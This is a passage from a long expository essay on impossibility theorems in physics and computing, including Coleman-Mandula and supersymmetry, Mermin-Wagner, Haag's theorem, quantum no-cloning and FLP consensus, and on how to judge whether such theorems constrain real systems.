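McGlinn's first assumption was the more restrictive, since a larger algebra might contain further generators that link the two kinds. Lochlainn O'Raifeartaigh dropped it in *Lorentz Invariance and Internal Symmetry* (1965) and allowed any Lie algebra with finitely many independent generators. A standard theorem about such algebras left four ways to fit the spacetime symmetries inside. One is essentially the trivial combination. Another needs shifts in more than four dimensions. In a third, according to Dardashti, one cannot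 always define the operation that guarantees that measurements give real numbers. The last puts the spacetime symmetries inside a single indivisible algebra, which O'Raifeartaigh also found physically unattractive. None of the four could explain the mass differences. The non-trivial combinations were mathematically possible, but O'Raifeartaigh rejected them on physical grounds.

Coleman and Mandula removed the limit on the number of generators. They also considered collisions, where the earlier theorems had considered only single particles. Their framework was the *S-matrix*, a table of amplitudes from which physicists calculate how likely each outcome of a collision is. They assumed that:

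1. The symmetries of the S-matrix include those of special relativity.
2. All particles have positive energy, and only finitely many types have a mass below any given value.
3. When two particles bounce off each other, the amplitude is an analytic function of the energy and the momentum transferred. (An analytic function is so smooth that its values on any small stretch fix it everywhere nearby.)
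4. Any two particles do scatter, at almost all energies.
5. The generators act on particles' momenta in a mathematically manageable way. Coleman and Mandula themselves called this condition "both technical and ugly".

If all five hold, the only possible combination is the trivial one.

The basic conflict is that relativity already fixes most of what happens in a collision, as a sketch in *Non-perturbative Methods in Supersymmetric Theories* illustrates. Suppose two identical particles meet head-on with momenta p and −p and leave with momenta p′ and −p′. Conservation of energy fixes the size of p′ but not its direction. Now add a hybrid symmetry that conserves a further quantity, made of products of momentum components. Adding up both particles before and after gives

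2pᵢpⱼ = 2p′ᵢp′ⱼ for every pair of components i and j.

This is possible only if p′ equals p or −p, so the particles can only continue straight ahead or bounce straight back. The amplitude is then zero at every other angle. But an analytic function that is zero over a range of angles is zero everywhere, so the particles never scatter, which contradicts the fourth condition.

Mandula stresses that the theorem needs both relativity and scattering. Eugene Wigner's 1937 model of the nucleus has a hybrid symmetry that freely mixes protons and neutrons with spin up and spin down, and it is consistent because it is not relativistic. Some relativistic models also have exact hybrid symmetries that classify bound states but no longer hold when those states collide. Particles can be grouped into hybrid families, but relativistic collisions don't conserve the quantities that define those families.

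### The assumption that was not on the list

Particles are either *fermions*, such as electrons and quarks, which have half-integer spin (½, 3/2 and so on), or *bosons*, such as photons, which have whole-number spin. Coleman and Mandula considered only symmetries that turn bosons into bosons and fermions into fermions. *Lie subalgebras of the Weyl algebra* says that this restriction and the accompanying use of Lie groups were "absolutely natural" in 1967. The restriction is also hard to find in the original paper. In *Assumptions of the Coleman-Mandula Theorem*, a question on a physics forum, JamalS (2014) reports reading in lecture notes that the theorem assumes "bosonic" generators, but not finding that assumption among its five conditions.

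The restriction matters once there are two particles. A symmetry generator acts on a pair as the sum of its actions on each member, so A = a₁ + a₂ and B = b₁ + b₂. For ordinary generators, actions on different particles commute, so a₁b₂ = b₂a₁. The mixed terms in AB − BA then cancel, leaving a sum over the two particles, so the commutator could also be a symmetry generator. For generators that turn bosons into fermions, swapping the order of two actions on different particles changes the sign, so a₁b₂ = −b₂a₁. The mixed terms then cancel in AB + BA, the *anticommutator*, but not in AB − BA.

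A proof that repeatedly forms commutators therefore cannot work for such generators. Haag, Lopuszański and Sohnius (1975), in *All Possible Generators of Supersymmetries of the S-Matrix*, give this as the reason the last part of Coleman and Mandula's argument fails for these generators.

A *graded Lie algebra* contains both even generators, which preserve a particle's class, and odd generators, which change it. Two odd generators combine through the anticommutator to give an even one, while every other pair combines through the commutator as before. An ordinary Lie algebra is the special case with no odd generators, so the wider language still includes everything the old one could describe. The odd generators produce *supersymmetry*. If Q is one of them and Q† reverses it, the anticommutator QQ† + Q†Q is a combination of energy and momentum, which generate shifts in time and space. Turning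 a boson into a fermion and back is therefore tied to moving through spacetime, so supersymmetry combines with spacetime symmetry in a nontrivial way.

Mathematicians had described graded algebras in the mid-1950s, more than ten years before Coleman and Mandula's paper. But according to CERN Courier's *Glimpses of superhistory* (2001), such algebras were still far outside mainstream particle physics in 1971, when Yuri Golfand and Evgeni Likhtman in Moscow published the first supersymmetric theory in four dimensions. Golfand and Likhtman wanted to account for the way the weak force distinguishes left from right. A year later, Dmitri Volkov and Vladimir Akulov in Kharkov were trying to explain why the neutrino, as physicists then believed, had no mass. Julius Wess and Bruno Zumino reached supersymmetry in 1974 from early string theory, as Zumino recounts in *Fermi-Bose Supersymmetry*. Dardashti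 found that none of the three groups' original papers mentions the Coleman-Mandula theorem, though Wess and Zumino explained in a footnote to a second paper why it did not apply.

This history fits poorly with the view that no-go theorems are useful guides for people building things. The theorem largely ended the search for hybrid symmetries, and people working on something else found the way around it. Someone could have found it by working through the mathematics systematically, but the one recorded near miss is discouraging. Jan Łopuszański considered generators of the right kind in a 1971 paper and rejected them, "prematurely", as he and his co-authors wrote four years later.

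### The limit returns

After supersymmetry was discovered, Haag and colleagues showed that the wider mathematical language allowed very little else. They kept the main assumptions of the 1967 theorem, added odd generators, and worked out every possible algebra for theories in which all particles have mass.

Their proof applies Coleman and Mandula's theorem to the combination QQ† + Q†Q, which is even for any odd generator Q. If Q carried more than half a unit of spin, this combination would include a component with more spin than the theorem allows an even generator to have, so the combination would have to be zero. But QQ† and Q†Q behave like squares, which are never negative, so their sum is zero only if Q is zero. Every odd generator must therefore carry exactly half a unit of spin. Theories can still differ in how many odd generators they have, how internal symmetries act on them, and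 their central charges, which are additional quantities that commute with everything.

Supersymmetry escapes the theorem but does not fulfill the original hopes. It puts particles of different spin in one family, but the members still have equal masses, as *Concepts of Symmetry in the Work of Wolfgang Pauli* (2008) points out, so the mass differences that had motivated McGlinn remain unexplained. A relativistic SU(6) also remains impossible, because the 1967 theorem still rules out the even generators it would need, such as those connecting spin ½ directly with spin 3/2.

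The new limit also has conditions. Haag and colleagues warn that it covers only symmetries visible in collisions, and that every impossibility statement needs re-examination if the lowest-energy state is not unique, as can happen when a symmetry is broken. If all particles are massless, a richer algebra is possible, in which internal and spacetime symmetries fuse completely. Mathematicians have also gone beyond graded algebras to structures that combine generators three at a time. Still, the 1975 result makes the case against hybrid symmetries stronger than it was in 1967, because physicists have now explored the most obvious extension of the mathematical language and found a single, tightly constrained exception.

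### Looking for the particles

An algebra can be consistent without describing the world. If supersymmetry were exact, the electron would have a bosonic partner of the same mass, which experimenters would have noticed long ago. So if nature is supersymmetric, something must break the symmetry and make the partners heavier. Greco (2026), in *Searches for strong production of supersymmetric particles with the ATLAS detector*, explains that many physicists expected some partners to be within reach of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN because heavier ones would undermine supersymmetry's explanation for the values of certain quantities in particle physics.

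The Large Hadron Collider has found no supersymmetric particles. *Search for supersymmetric particle pair production* (CMS Collaboration, November 2026) reported no excess over the predictions of the standard theory in collisions that produced two oppositely charged electrons or muons and an apparent loss of momentum. In the models it considered, this excludes charginos (partners of the Higgs and of the particles that carry the weak force) up to 1,120 GeV, about 1,200 times the mass of a proton, and partners of the electron and muon up to 700 GeV. *Reinterpretation of searches for supersymmetry in models with variable R-parity-violating coupling strength* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2026) combined thirteen earlier searches. In one class of models, it found that the partner of the gluon must weigh at least 1.8 TeV, whether the lightest partner decays at once or lives long enough to travel through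 the detector.

Such limits depend on the model. Searches for squarks, the partners of quarks, often assume that the gluon's partner is too heavy to matter. *Shortcomings of the squark simplified model* (2026) estimates that if that partner is less than about three times as heavy as the squarks, the same data exclude squarks up to a mass of more than 2.4 TeV, a tighter limit than the simple model gives. Other assumptions can weaken a limit. The algebra does not predict how heavy the partners are, so no collider can rule out supersymmetry altogether, though each failed search makes the versions that physicists found most attractive less likely.

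### A neutrino on a grid

Nielsen and Ninomiya's lattice theorem concerned a more practical goal. Physicists who calculate the behaviour of quarks on a grid wanted to include particles with a single handedness, such as the neutrino, which experimenters have only observed as left-handed.

The difficulty already appears in one dimension, where handedness is the direction of travel. In suitable units, a massless particle with momentum p has energy E = p if it moves right and E = −p if it moves left. On a grid with spacing a, two waves whose momenta differ by 2π/a have the same values at every grid point, so the graph of energy against momentum must repeat every 2π/a. A continuous graph that repeats and crosses zero while rising must also cross it while falling. The simplest choice, E = sin(pa)/a, looks like E = p near p = 0, but it crosses zero again at p = π/a, where it slopes downwards and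 so adds an unwanted particle moving left. Nielsen and Ninomiya proved that in three dimensions, too, every left-handed particle on such a grid comes with a right-handed one, provided that points influence each other only over short distances and a few other conditions hold.

Kaplan and Shamir added a fifth dimension to the grid, in which massless particles of one handedness stay on one wall and those of the other handedness stay on a second wall some distance away. The unwanted partner still exists, but it hardly affects what happens on the first wall. These *domain-wall fermions* work well for the strong force, which acts equally on both handednesses. The weak force is harder to include because it would have to act on one wall but not the other.

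Supersymmetry can succeed as physics only if it exists in nature, but the grid's fifth dimension doesn't have to exist outside the computer, so a change of mathematics was enough for this purpose. Each extra layer of the grid adds computing time. The separation between left- and right-handed particles is perfect only if the walls are infinitely far apart. At any distance a computer can handle, the two kinds mix slightly, so physicists choose a distance at which the mixing is too small to matter.

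## Infinite size and perfect accuracy: what remains of a theorem at realistic scale

Many impossibility theorems depend on an infinite or exact assumption that no real system can meet, such as perfect separation on Kaplan and Shamir's grid. When such an assumption holds only approximately, the constraint may almost disappear or remain nearly as strict, and one can seldom tell from the theorem's wording which will happen.

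### Order in a flat magnet

Each atom in a magnet has a spin, which acts like a small arrow. Neighbouring spins have less energy when they point the same way, but heat knocks them out of line. A magnet has *long-range order* if its spins still tend to agree however far apart they are. In 1966 Pierre Hohenberg proved that the corresponding order is impossible in a one- or two-dimensional superfluid or superconductor at any temperature above absolute zero. David Mermin and Herbert Wagner, who knew of his work, extended the proof to magnets. Their paper came out about six months before his, so physicists often leave his name off the theorem. Halperin (2018) complains about this omission in *On the Hohenberg-Mermin-Wagner theorem and its limitations*.

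The version for magnets assumes that the sheet is infinite, that the arrows have no preferred direction, and that the forces between them fall off quickly with distance. Experimenters have nevertheless found magnetic order in crystals only a few atoms thick. The usual explanation is that real crystals have *anisotropy*, a direction in which the arrows prefer to point. *Magnetic Anisotropy in Two-dimensional van der Waals Magnetic Materials and Their Heterostructures* (2025) draws the same conclusion from the theorem but does not examine the assumption of infinite size.

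Suppose that the arrows can turn only within the plane of the sheet, and let θ be the angle of each. Turning them all together costs no energy, so a twist spread over a long distance costs very little. Halperin gives the cost as

(ρ/2) ∫ |∇θ|² d²r,

where ρ measures the stiffness of the sheet. One can think of any disturbance as a sum of waves. At temperature T (in units of energy), a wave with wavenumber k, which is 2π divided by its wavelength, has an average squared size proportional to T/ρk², so the longest waves are the largest. But there are few of them. In two dimensions the number of waves with wavenumber near k is proportional to k, so the total disturbance is proportional to

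∫ k dk / k² = ∫ dk / k,

which is a logarithm. Waves between one and two millimetres long contribute as much as waves between one and two kilometres long, and each doubling of the sheet's width adds the same fixed amount. In three dimensions the total stays finite however large the magnet is. In one dimension it grows in proportion to the length.

For two arrows a distance r apart, in a sheet whose atoms are a distance a apart, the mean squared difference in angle is about

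(T/πρ) ln(r/a).

If T/πρ = 0.01, the temperature is about 3% of the stiffness. A sheet with 10⁸ atoms along each side is a few centimetres wide. The logarithm of 10⁸ is 18.4, so the mean squared difference between arrows at opposite edges is 0.184. The typical difference is the square root of that, 0.43 radians or about 25 degrees, so the arrows still roughly agree. If the sheet were as wide as the observable universe, the logarithm would be only 84 and the typical difference about 53 degrees. The difference still grows without limit as the sheet gets larger, as the theorem requires. Temperature matters far more than size. At ten times the temperature, the typical difference across the small sheet would be 78 degrees.

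### Real sheets and real chains

Halperin examines which kinds of order the theorem covers, not the size of samples. Even an infinite sheet can have more order than the theorem is usually thought to allow. Hohenberg stressed from the start that a film without perfect order might still flow as a superfluid, and might lose that ability at a sharply defined temperature. In the sheet of turning arrows, agreement between arrows fades only as a small power of the distance between them, which physicists call quasi-long-range order. In a two-dimensional crystal, the atoms drift out of step with a perfect grid over long distances, but the directions of the bonds between neighbours can stay aligned over any distance. Perfect magnetic order should also be possible if the forces between the arrows fall off more slowly than 1/r⁴.

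Palle and Sunko (2021), in *Physical limitations of the Hohenberg-Mermin-Wagner theorem*, worked out the numbers for finite samples. For a single superconducting layer of width L, they found that the theorem limits the temperature T_c at which superconductivity sets in to

T_c < T_F / ln(kL).

T_F, the Fermi temperature, is a measure of the electrons' energy and is around 10,000 kelvin, and k is roughly one per ångström (a tenth of a nanometre). For a layer one centimetre wide, the logarithm is again about 18, which gives an upper limit on T_c of around 500 kelvin. Experimenters have seen single layers of one material superconduct at about 100 kelvin. A layer would have to be about 10³³ metres wide, a million times the width of the observable universe, before the theorem forced T_c below that. Palle and Sunko found only one earlier comment on such numbers, in unpublished lecture notes by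 the physicist Anthony Leggett, although the theorem had been in textbooks for decades.

The limit is only an upper bound, so although this theorem does not rule out superconductivity at 400 kelvin, no material may ever achieve it.

For magnets, the theorem retains more of its force. With N atoms and a coupling of strength J between the arrows, Palle and Sunko's limits on the magnetization m, as a fraction of its maximum, are approximately

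m² ≤ (2J/T) / [ln(N/2) + ln(J/T)] for a sheet,

m³ ≤ 4J / (π²T√N) for a chain.

At a temperature of one tenth of J, a sheet with 10⁸ atoms along each side can have at most 72% of full magnetization, compared with 7% for a chain of 10⁸ atoms. The theorem therefore matters much more for building a magnetic chain than a sheet, because a large number has a large square root but a small logarithm.

These are upper limits, so a sheet may have less order than they allow. In *Breaking through the Mermin-Wagner limit in 2D van der Waals magnets*, Jenkins, Rózsa and colleagues (2022) simulated a sheet one micrometre square, with eight million atoms whose arrows could point in any direction in space. With no preferred direction, the arrows stayed aligned up to about 23 kelvin. Adding a preferred direction, the usual explanation for the order, raised this only to about 27 kelvin, so it accounts for little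 of the order at this size. Jenkins and colleagues estimate that a sheet would have to be between 10¹⁵ and 10²⁵ metres wide before the 23-kelvin limit fell below 1 kelvin. An extrapolation over more than twenty powers of ten can't be precise, but every laboratory sample is far smaller than even the low end of that range.

A finite sheet has a different weakness, which is that its arrows can all point the same way while that shared direction drifts. In the simulation, the direction stayed within about 5 degrees of its average for 40 nanoseconds, which is much too short to show that a memory device would keep its data. Jenkins and colleagues suggest that a slight anisotropy, perhaps from the material underneath, could hold the direction steady.

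The assumption that no direction is preferred is as delicate as the assumption of infinite size. Palle and Sunko show that weak random disorder replaces the logarithm of the sheet's size with the logarithm of the ratio between the coupling and the disorder. If the coupling is a hundred times stronger than the disorder, that logarithm is less than 5, even in an infinite sheet. A weak link to a neighbouring layer has the same effect. Any one of these departures from the ideal can restore the order, so the physical reason for the order may differ from sample to sample.

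### Haag's theorem and calculations in a box

Quantum field theory treats particles as disturbances in fields that fill space. The equations for interacting fields are too hard to solve exactly, so physicists often use the *interaction picture*. They split the energy into the part that the fields would have without interactions and the part due to the interactions. The fields then change over time as if they were free (not interacting), while the interactions change the state of the system. The method requires an exact translation between the free and interacting descriptions that preserves all probabilities. Julian Schwinger's 1948 calculation of the electron's magnetism helped to establish the method.

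Rudolf Haag showed in lectures at CERN in 1952–53 that no such translation exists. *How Haag-tied is QFT, really?* (Mitsch, Gilton and Freeborn, 2022) sets out a standard version of the proof, which assumes that both fields obey the symmetries of special relativity and that each has exactly one vacuum, a lowest-energy state that is the same everywhere and for every observer.

Suppose that at some instant an exact translation turns the free field into the supposedly interacting field. Both fields respond in the same way to shifts and rotations in space, so the translation must also turn one vacuum into the other. At that instant, the correlations between the field's values at any two points are therefore the same in both vacuums. In relativity, two events too far apart for light to pass between them are simultaneous for some observer, so the match extends to all such pairs of events, and from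 there to all pairs. By the Jost-Schroer theorem, a field with the correlations of a free field is itself free, so the supposedly interacting field has no interactions.

The proof needs infinite space because in a box the laws can't be the same after every shift and for every observer. For a rough calculation of how the box's size matters, suppose the free and the interacting vacuum overlap by 99% in each region of space, where 100% would mean they were identical. Their total overlap is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, for 100 independent regions, and about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ for 10,000. In infinite space it is exactly zero, and no state in the free description can then represent the interacting vacuum.

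Many of physicists' sums would come out infinite in infinite, continuous space, so they impose cut-offs, which exclude distances above one limit and below another and leave a finite number of variables. The cut-offs break the symmetries of relativity, so Haag's theorem no longer applies. Physicists then adjust the theory's parameters until the predictions stop depending on the cut-offs, a step called renormalization. Tony Duncan and Michael Miller, whose arguments Mitsch and colleagues review, conclude that the cut-offs physicists need anyway also let them avoid the theorem.

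Miller adds that the measured quantities hardly change when the long-distance cut-off is removed, partly because no detector registers radiation of arbitrarily low energy. The theorem concerns the overlap between the two vacuums, which nobody measures. If Miller is right, this overlap shrinks toward zero as the box grows, but the predictions stay almost the same.

This account is incomplete, because some widely used ways of controlling the infinite sums keep relativistic symmetry intact. Miller expects that some other assumption must fail in those cases but doesn't show which one. Lutz Klaczynski objects that removing the cut-offs restores the symmetry, so the theorem applies again. Klaczynski thinks the calculations still work because renormalization gives the free and interacting fields different masses, so no exact translation links them and physicists are no longer using the interaction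 picture. On the question of symmetry, Freeborn and colleagues argue that physicists restore it only for the few terms they calculate, not for the whole theory.

John Earman and Doreen Fraser want quantum field theory to unite quantum mechanics and special relativity consistently. A theory on a finite grid does not do this, however well its predictions agree with experiment, so they think Haag's theorem still applies and physicists must give up the interaction picture. Mathematically sound alternatives exist, including one that Haag helped to develop, but when Mitsch and colleagues surveyed the field, nobody had built a rigorous model of realistic interacting particles.

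Haag's theorem is thus decisive for one goal and close to irrelevant for another. Klaczynski (2016) notes in *Haag's theorem in renormalised quantum field theories* that standard textbooks do not mention it. That omission is defensible if the goal is to predict the outcome of a collision, though confidence that the theorem can be ignored comes mostly from agreement with experiment. The theorem does not estimate the error that a finite box introduces.

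### Copying an unknown quantum state

A *qubit* is the simplest quantum system, such as the spin of an electron. It can be in the state |0⟩, the state |1⟩, or a combination of the two. In 1982 Nick Herbert published a scheme for sending messages faster than light that depended on copying a qubit in an unknown state. William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek, and separately Dennis Dieks, responded by proving that no machine can make such copies. Scarani, Iblisdir and colleagues give a short proof in *Quantum cloning*.

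In quantum mechanics, whatever a machine does to two states separately, it also does to their sum. Suppose that a machine starts with the original and a blank qubit, and copies both basic states correctly:

|0⟩ → |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ → |1⟩|1⟩.

An equal combination of the two then becomes

(|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 → (|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2.

But two true copies of that combination would be

½ (|0⟩|0⟩ + |0⟩|1⟩ + |1⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩).

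If someone checks whether each qubit is 0 or 1, the machine's two qubits always agree, whereas two true copies would disagree half the time. Allowing for changes inside the machine does not remove this difference.

A machine can copy a qubit perfectly if the qubit is guaranteed to be either |0⟩ or |1⟩, so the no-cloning theorem doesn't affect ordinary information. Eugene Wigner came close to the theorem in 1961. He supposed that being alive corresponds to a particular quantum state, found that almost no physical process duplicates such a state, and wrote that reproduction "appears to be a miracle". But cells copy DNA, which stores information in the kinds of molecule present rather than in delicate combinations of quantum states.

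The no-cloning theorem rules out only perfect copies. Its proof leaves open the possibility of copies that are 99.9999% accurate, which would be good enough for almost anyone. Quantum cryptography, for example, relies on the fact that an eavesdropper who copies the qubits in a message disturbs them. If nearly perfect copying were possible, the disturbance could be too small to notice, and the theorem would not keep the message secure.

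Physicists measure the quality of a copy by its *fidelity*, the probability that it passes a test for being in the original state. A qubit in a random state has an average fidelity of 1/2. Measuring the original along a random direction and preparing two new qubits to match the result gives 2/3. Keeping the original, adding a random qubit and forgetting which is which gives 3/4. In 1996 Bužek and Hillery, in *Quantum copying*, described a machine that reaches 5/6. When the original is |0⟩, the machine produces

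√(2/3) |0⟩|0⟩|↑⟩ + √(1/3) [(|0⟩|1⟩ + |1⟩|0⟩)/√2] |↓⟩,

where the arrows are two states of an extra qubit inside the machine. With probability 2/3 both copies are right, and with probability 1/3 exactly one of them is. Each copy is therefore right with probability 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6, and the result is the same for every original state.

Bužek and Hillery did not know whether a better machine was possible. Bruß, DiVincenzo and colleagues proved in *Optimal universal and state-dependent quantum cloning* that it is not. They considered every quantum process that acts on the original, a blank qubit and any amount of extra equipment, makes two equally good copies, and treats all states alike. The highest fidelity any such process can reach is 5/6.

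Nicolas Gisin derived the same limit from the ban on signals faster than light. In Herbert's scheme, Alice and Bob share a pair of qubits in the singlet state, and Alice measures hers along one of two axes. Bob's qubit alone reveals nothing about her choice. If he could copy it perfectly, he could check whether the two copies agreed along one of the axes. They would always agree if Alice had chosen that axis, but only half the time if she had chosen the other, so he would receive a signal from her instantly. Gisin calculated how good the copies could be without giving Bob any information about her choice, and the answer was again 5/6. A copier that did better would violate both quantum mechanics and the ban on signals faster than light.

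If an eavesdropper uses Bužek and Hillery's machine, keeps one copy and sends on the other, the receiver will therefore find errors in a sixth of the tests, which is easy to notice. With a machine that makes unequal copies, the eavesdropper can send on a better copy but must keep a worse one.

The limit weakens when there are more originals. Starting with N qubits in the same unknown state, the best machine that produces M copies has a fidelity of

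(MN + M + N) / [M(N + 2)].

The best possible average fidelity for copies of an unknown qubit is 5/6, or about 83%, when two copies are made from one original, and 99.5% when 200 copies are made from 100 identical originals. According to Scarani and colleagues, light pulses in telephone and internet cables contain about 100 photons in the same state when they reach an amplifier, so the amplifier can copy them almost perfectly even though the no-cloning theorem applies to it.

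### Fragile and robust theorems

A theorem is *fragile* if the limit it imposes becomes negligible when its assumptions hold only approximately, and *robust* if a substantial limit remains. A theorem can be fragile in one application and robust in another. For example, the Hohenberg-Mermin-Wagner theorem is fragile for a superconducting sheet but fairly robust for a magnetic chain, and the no-cloning theorem is robust for one photon but unimportant for a bright pulse.

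To find out which label fits a given case, we need a quantitative version of the theorem, a formula that relates the size of the departure from the ideal to how much of the goal is still achievable. The formula also has to measure something the builder cares about. In the case of Haag's theorem, the interaction picture would look hopeless in any large box if we judged it by a formula for the overlap of the two vacuums, although its predictions are excellent.

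Without a quantitative version of an impossibility theorem, it proves little to say that no real system is infinite or perfectly accurate, or that the exact goal is impossible. Before Bruß and colleagues found the best possible fidelity for copying qubits, anyone could have said that no real copier is perfect. Löb's theorem assumes a reasoner that can use proofs of any length, so the versions for reasoners with limited resources are the ones that apply to real machines.

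## Six tests for whether a theorem transfers

Whether a theorem limits a real system depends on six questions, and a quantitative version of the theorem answers only one of them. Each question can serve as a test. A theorem *passes* if the answer is a reason to think it limits the system, and *fails* if the answer is a reason to think it doesn't.

No single source sets out all six tests. The goal, fit and recurrence tests come mainly from Dardashti, and Freeborn and colleagues add to the goal test. The approximation test generalizes what Palle and Sunko did for thin superconductors. The cost test draws on Cuffaro's comparison of what different classical machines need, and the quantifier test comes from computer science.

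### The tests

1. *Goal test*: is the goal that the theorem rules out the one the builder needs, or a stronger one? A proof against a strong goal leaves weaker goals open. Von Neumann, for example, excluded only hidden variables that obey an addition rule they didn't need to obey. A theorem passes if the builder needs the very thing it rules out, and fails if something weaker would do.
2. *Fit test*: does the real system meet every assumption, including those carried by the choice of mathematics? Supersymmetry got past Coleman and Mandula's theorem through an assumption that was not among their five conditions. One false assumption is enough for a theorem to fail.
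3. *Approximation test*: if the assumptions hold only nearly, how much of the conclusion remains at realistic scale? Without this test, almost any theorem about an infinite or perfect system would look irrelevant. The theorem against magnetic order passes for a long chain of atoms and fails for a sheet of ordinary size. If nobody has worked out the numbers, the result is undecided.
4. *Quantifier test*: does the theorem say that every case fails, or only that some case does, and will that case arise? Every quantum copying machine fails on some states. Ordinary data never involves those states, but quantum cryptography uses them on purpose. A theorem passes if the failing cases will occur in use, or if somebody can make them occur.
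5. *Recurrence test*: once an assumption is relaxed, does a similar theorem return under weaker assumptions? Haag and colleagues widened Coleman and Mandula's mathematics and found that it allowed supersymmetry and little else. A theorem passes if the new limit still blocks what the builder wants.
6. *Cost test*: what does escaping the theorem cost, and is that cost acceptable? Kaplan and Shamir paid for their fifth dimension in computing time, which physicists could afford. A theorem passes if the price is too high.

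The results of the six tests can't simply be added up. A theorem that fails the fit test may still constrain a system, either because the theorem's assumptions nearly hold or because a stronger theorem replaces it. The cost test also depends on who bears the burden, so two builders can reach different verdicts on the same theorem. Two theorems from computer science are good cases for trying out the tests, because engineers have had decades to learn what these theorems prevent.

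### Computers that have to agree

Suppose several computers hold copies of a bank's database and must agree whether to record or discard a payment. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement if messages may take arbitrarily long and one computer may crash.

The theorem otherwise assumes favorable conditions. The network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, though perhaps late and out of order. At most one computer crashes, and it simply stops, without sending false messages. But the computers have no synchronized clocks and cannot tell a crashed computer from a slow one. The goal is also modest. Each computer starts with a 0 or a 1, at least one must eventually decide on a value, no two may decide differently, and both values must be possible results. A useful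 protocol would have to do more, so proving that even this is impossible makes the theorem stronger.

The state of the whole system, including messages in transit, is *open* if it could still lead to either decision and *settled* if it could lead to only one. The proof has three steps.

The first step shows that some starting state is open. Suppose every combination of starting values were settled. Some combination leads to 0 and another leads to 1, and changing one computer's value at a time turns the first into the second. One of these changes must flip the result from 0 to 1. But if the computer whose value changed crashes before sending anything, the others have to decide without it. They can't tell the combinations before and after the change apart, so they would reach the same decision in both, which is a contradiction.

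Next, Fischer and colleagues show that the network can deliver any waiting message, perhaps after some delay, and leave an open system open. Suppose instead that delivering a certain message to computer P always settled the result. Then there would be two states, one step apart, where delivering the message settles the result on 0 in one and on 1 in the other. If the step between them belongs to another computer, it doesn't affect the delivery, so the two can happen in either order and lead to the same state. That state would be settled on both 0 and 1, which is a contradiction. If the step belongs to P, P could go silent just before taking it, and the others would have to decide without it. But P may only be slow, and when it resumes, it can still go either way. Both results would then remain possible after the others had already chosen one, which is also a contradiction.

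Finally, the network can serve the computers in turn forever, delivering each one's oldest message at a moment that keeps the outcome open. Every message arrives and no computer crashes, but none ever decides. The mere possibility of a crash can prevent a decision, because it means the computers cannot safely wait for one another.

Fischer and colleagues did not think they had shown that the problem was unsolvable in practice. They called for more realistic assumptions about timing and for looser requirements, such as finishing with probability 1. They also gave a protocol that always works if most of the computers are running at the start and none crashes later.

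### Coins, clocks and what databases give up

*Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus* (Aspnes, 2018) sorts the ways around the theorem into four groups: randomness, timing assumptions, failure detectors, and more powerful shared-memory operations.

Michael Ben-Or published the first randomized protocol in 1983. Suppose there are five computers, of which at most two may crash. In each round, every computer sends its current preference to all five and waits for three votes, since two may never arrive. If all three votes are for the same value, that value has a majority of the five, and the computer announces it. Otherwise, it announces that it found no majority. Each computer then waits for three announcements. If at least one contains a value, the computer adopts that value as its new preference, and if all three contain it, the computer decides on it. If none contains a value, the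 computer tosses a coin to choose its next preference.

Two computers can never decide differently. Each computer votes once per round, so only one value can have a majority. If three of the five computers announce that value, any computer that receives messages from three computers must receive at least one announcing it, and so adopts the value. Every computer still running then votes the same way in the next round and decides.

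The coins break deadlocks. *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) illustrates this with two computers that prefer different values: if one of them chooses again at random, it has a 50% chance of matching the other, whatever the other does. The tosses could in principle stay unlucky forever, but the probability of that is zero. This method can be slow. In the worst case, the expected running time of Ben-Or's protocol grows exponentially, although later protocols are faster.

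Randomness cannot guarantee that a protocol finishes in every possible run. Aspnes points out that if a randomized protocol did, replacing its coin tosses with fixed values would give the deterministic protocol that the theorem rules out. The theorem therefore passes the recurrence test, but only for a builder who requires the protocol to finish in every run rather than with probability 1.

Most practical systems rely on timing instead. Cynthia Dwork, Nancy Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer showed that agreement is possible under *partial synchrony*, in which message delays have an unknown limit, or a known limit that holds only after some unknown time. *Half a Century of Distributed Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Consensus* (2024) notes that many well-known practical protocols implicitly assume this. Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg showed that even a failure detector that makes mistakes can be enough for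 agreement.

Such systems give up guaranteed progress to protect agreement. Stanford University's *The Raft Consensus Algorithm* describes a widely used protocol in which computers elect a leader and copy its list of commands. Two computers must never carry out different commands at the same place in the list, but the system is guaranteed to keep working only while a majority of the computers are up.

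Lianza and Snook's *A Byzantine failure in the real world* describes an incident at the internet company Cloudflare on 2 November 2020 in which progress did fail. A faulty network switch cut one of three computers off from the leader, though it could still reach the third. The isolated computer kept calling elections, so no data could be written until the switch recovered about six minutes later. Customers had trouble for six hours and 33 minutes, mainly because a separate software defect forced Cloudflare to rebuild copies of a large database. The 1985 theorem assumes a network that never loses messages, and this switch was losing them, so the incident was not an example of what the theorem describes. But the system did stop rather than let its computers disagree, as its designers had chosen.

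Bad network conditions are common enough to matter. *An Analysis of Network-Partitioning Failures in Cloud Systems* (Alquraan, Takruri and colleagues, 2018) examined 136 failures in 25 widely used systems, all caused by faults that split a network into parts. Most had catastrophic effects, such as lost data. The paper covers only known failures, so it doesn't show how often a split causes harm. Losing data is also worse than anything the 1985 theorem makes unavoidable.

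The theorem thus fails the goal test for most builders, who can accept a system that almost always finishes, and it fails the fit test wherever delays have a limit. People have still built databases whose computers agree, but on a network with unlimited delays, no builder can guarantee that the computers will reach a decision.

### Programs that may never stop

Turing's proof that no program can solve the halting problem is shorter. If a checker could always determine correctly whether a given program stops on a given input, one could write a program D that takes the text of any program and runs the checker to see whether that program stops when given its own text. If the checker outputs "stops", D runs forever, and if it outputs "runs forever", D stops. When D is given its own text, the checker's output about D is therefore wrong in either case.

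Turing proved that every checker fails on some program, but that program can differ from one checker to the next. No single program defeats every checker, because for any one program and input, either the checker that always answers "stops" or the one that always answers "runs forever" is right. The difficulty is finding one checker that works for all programs.

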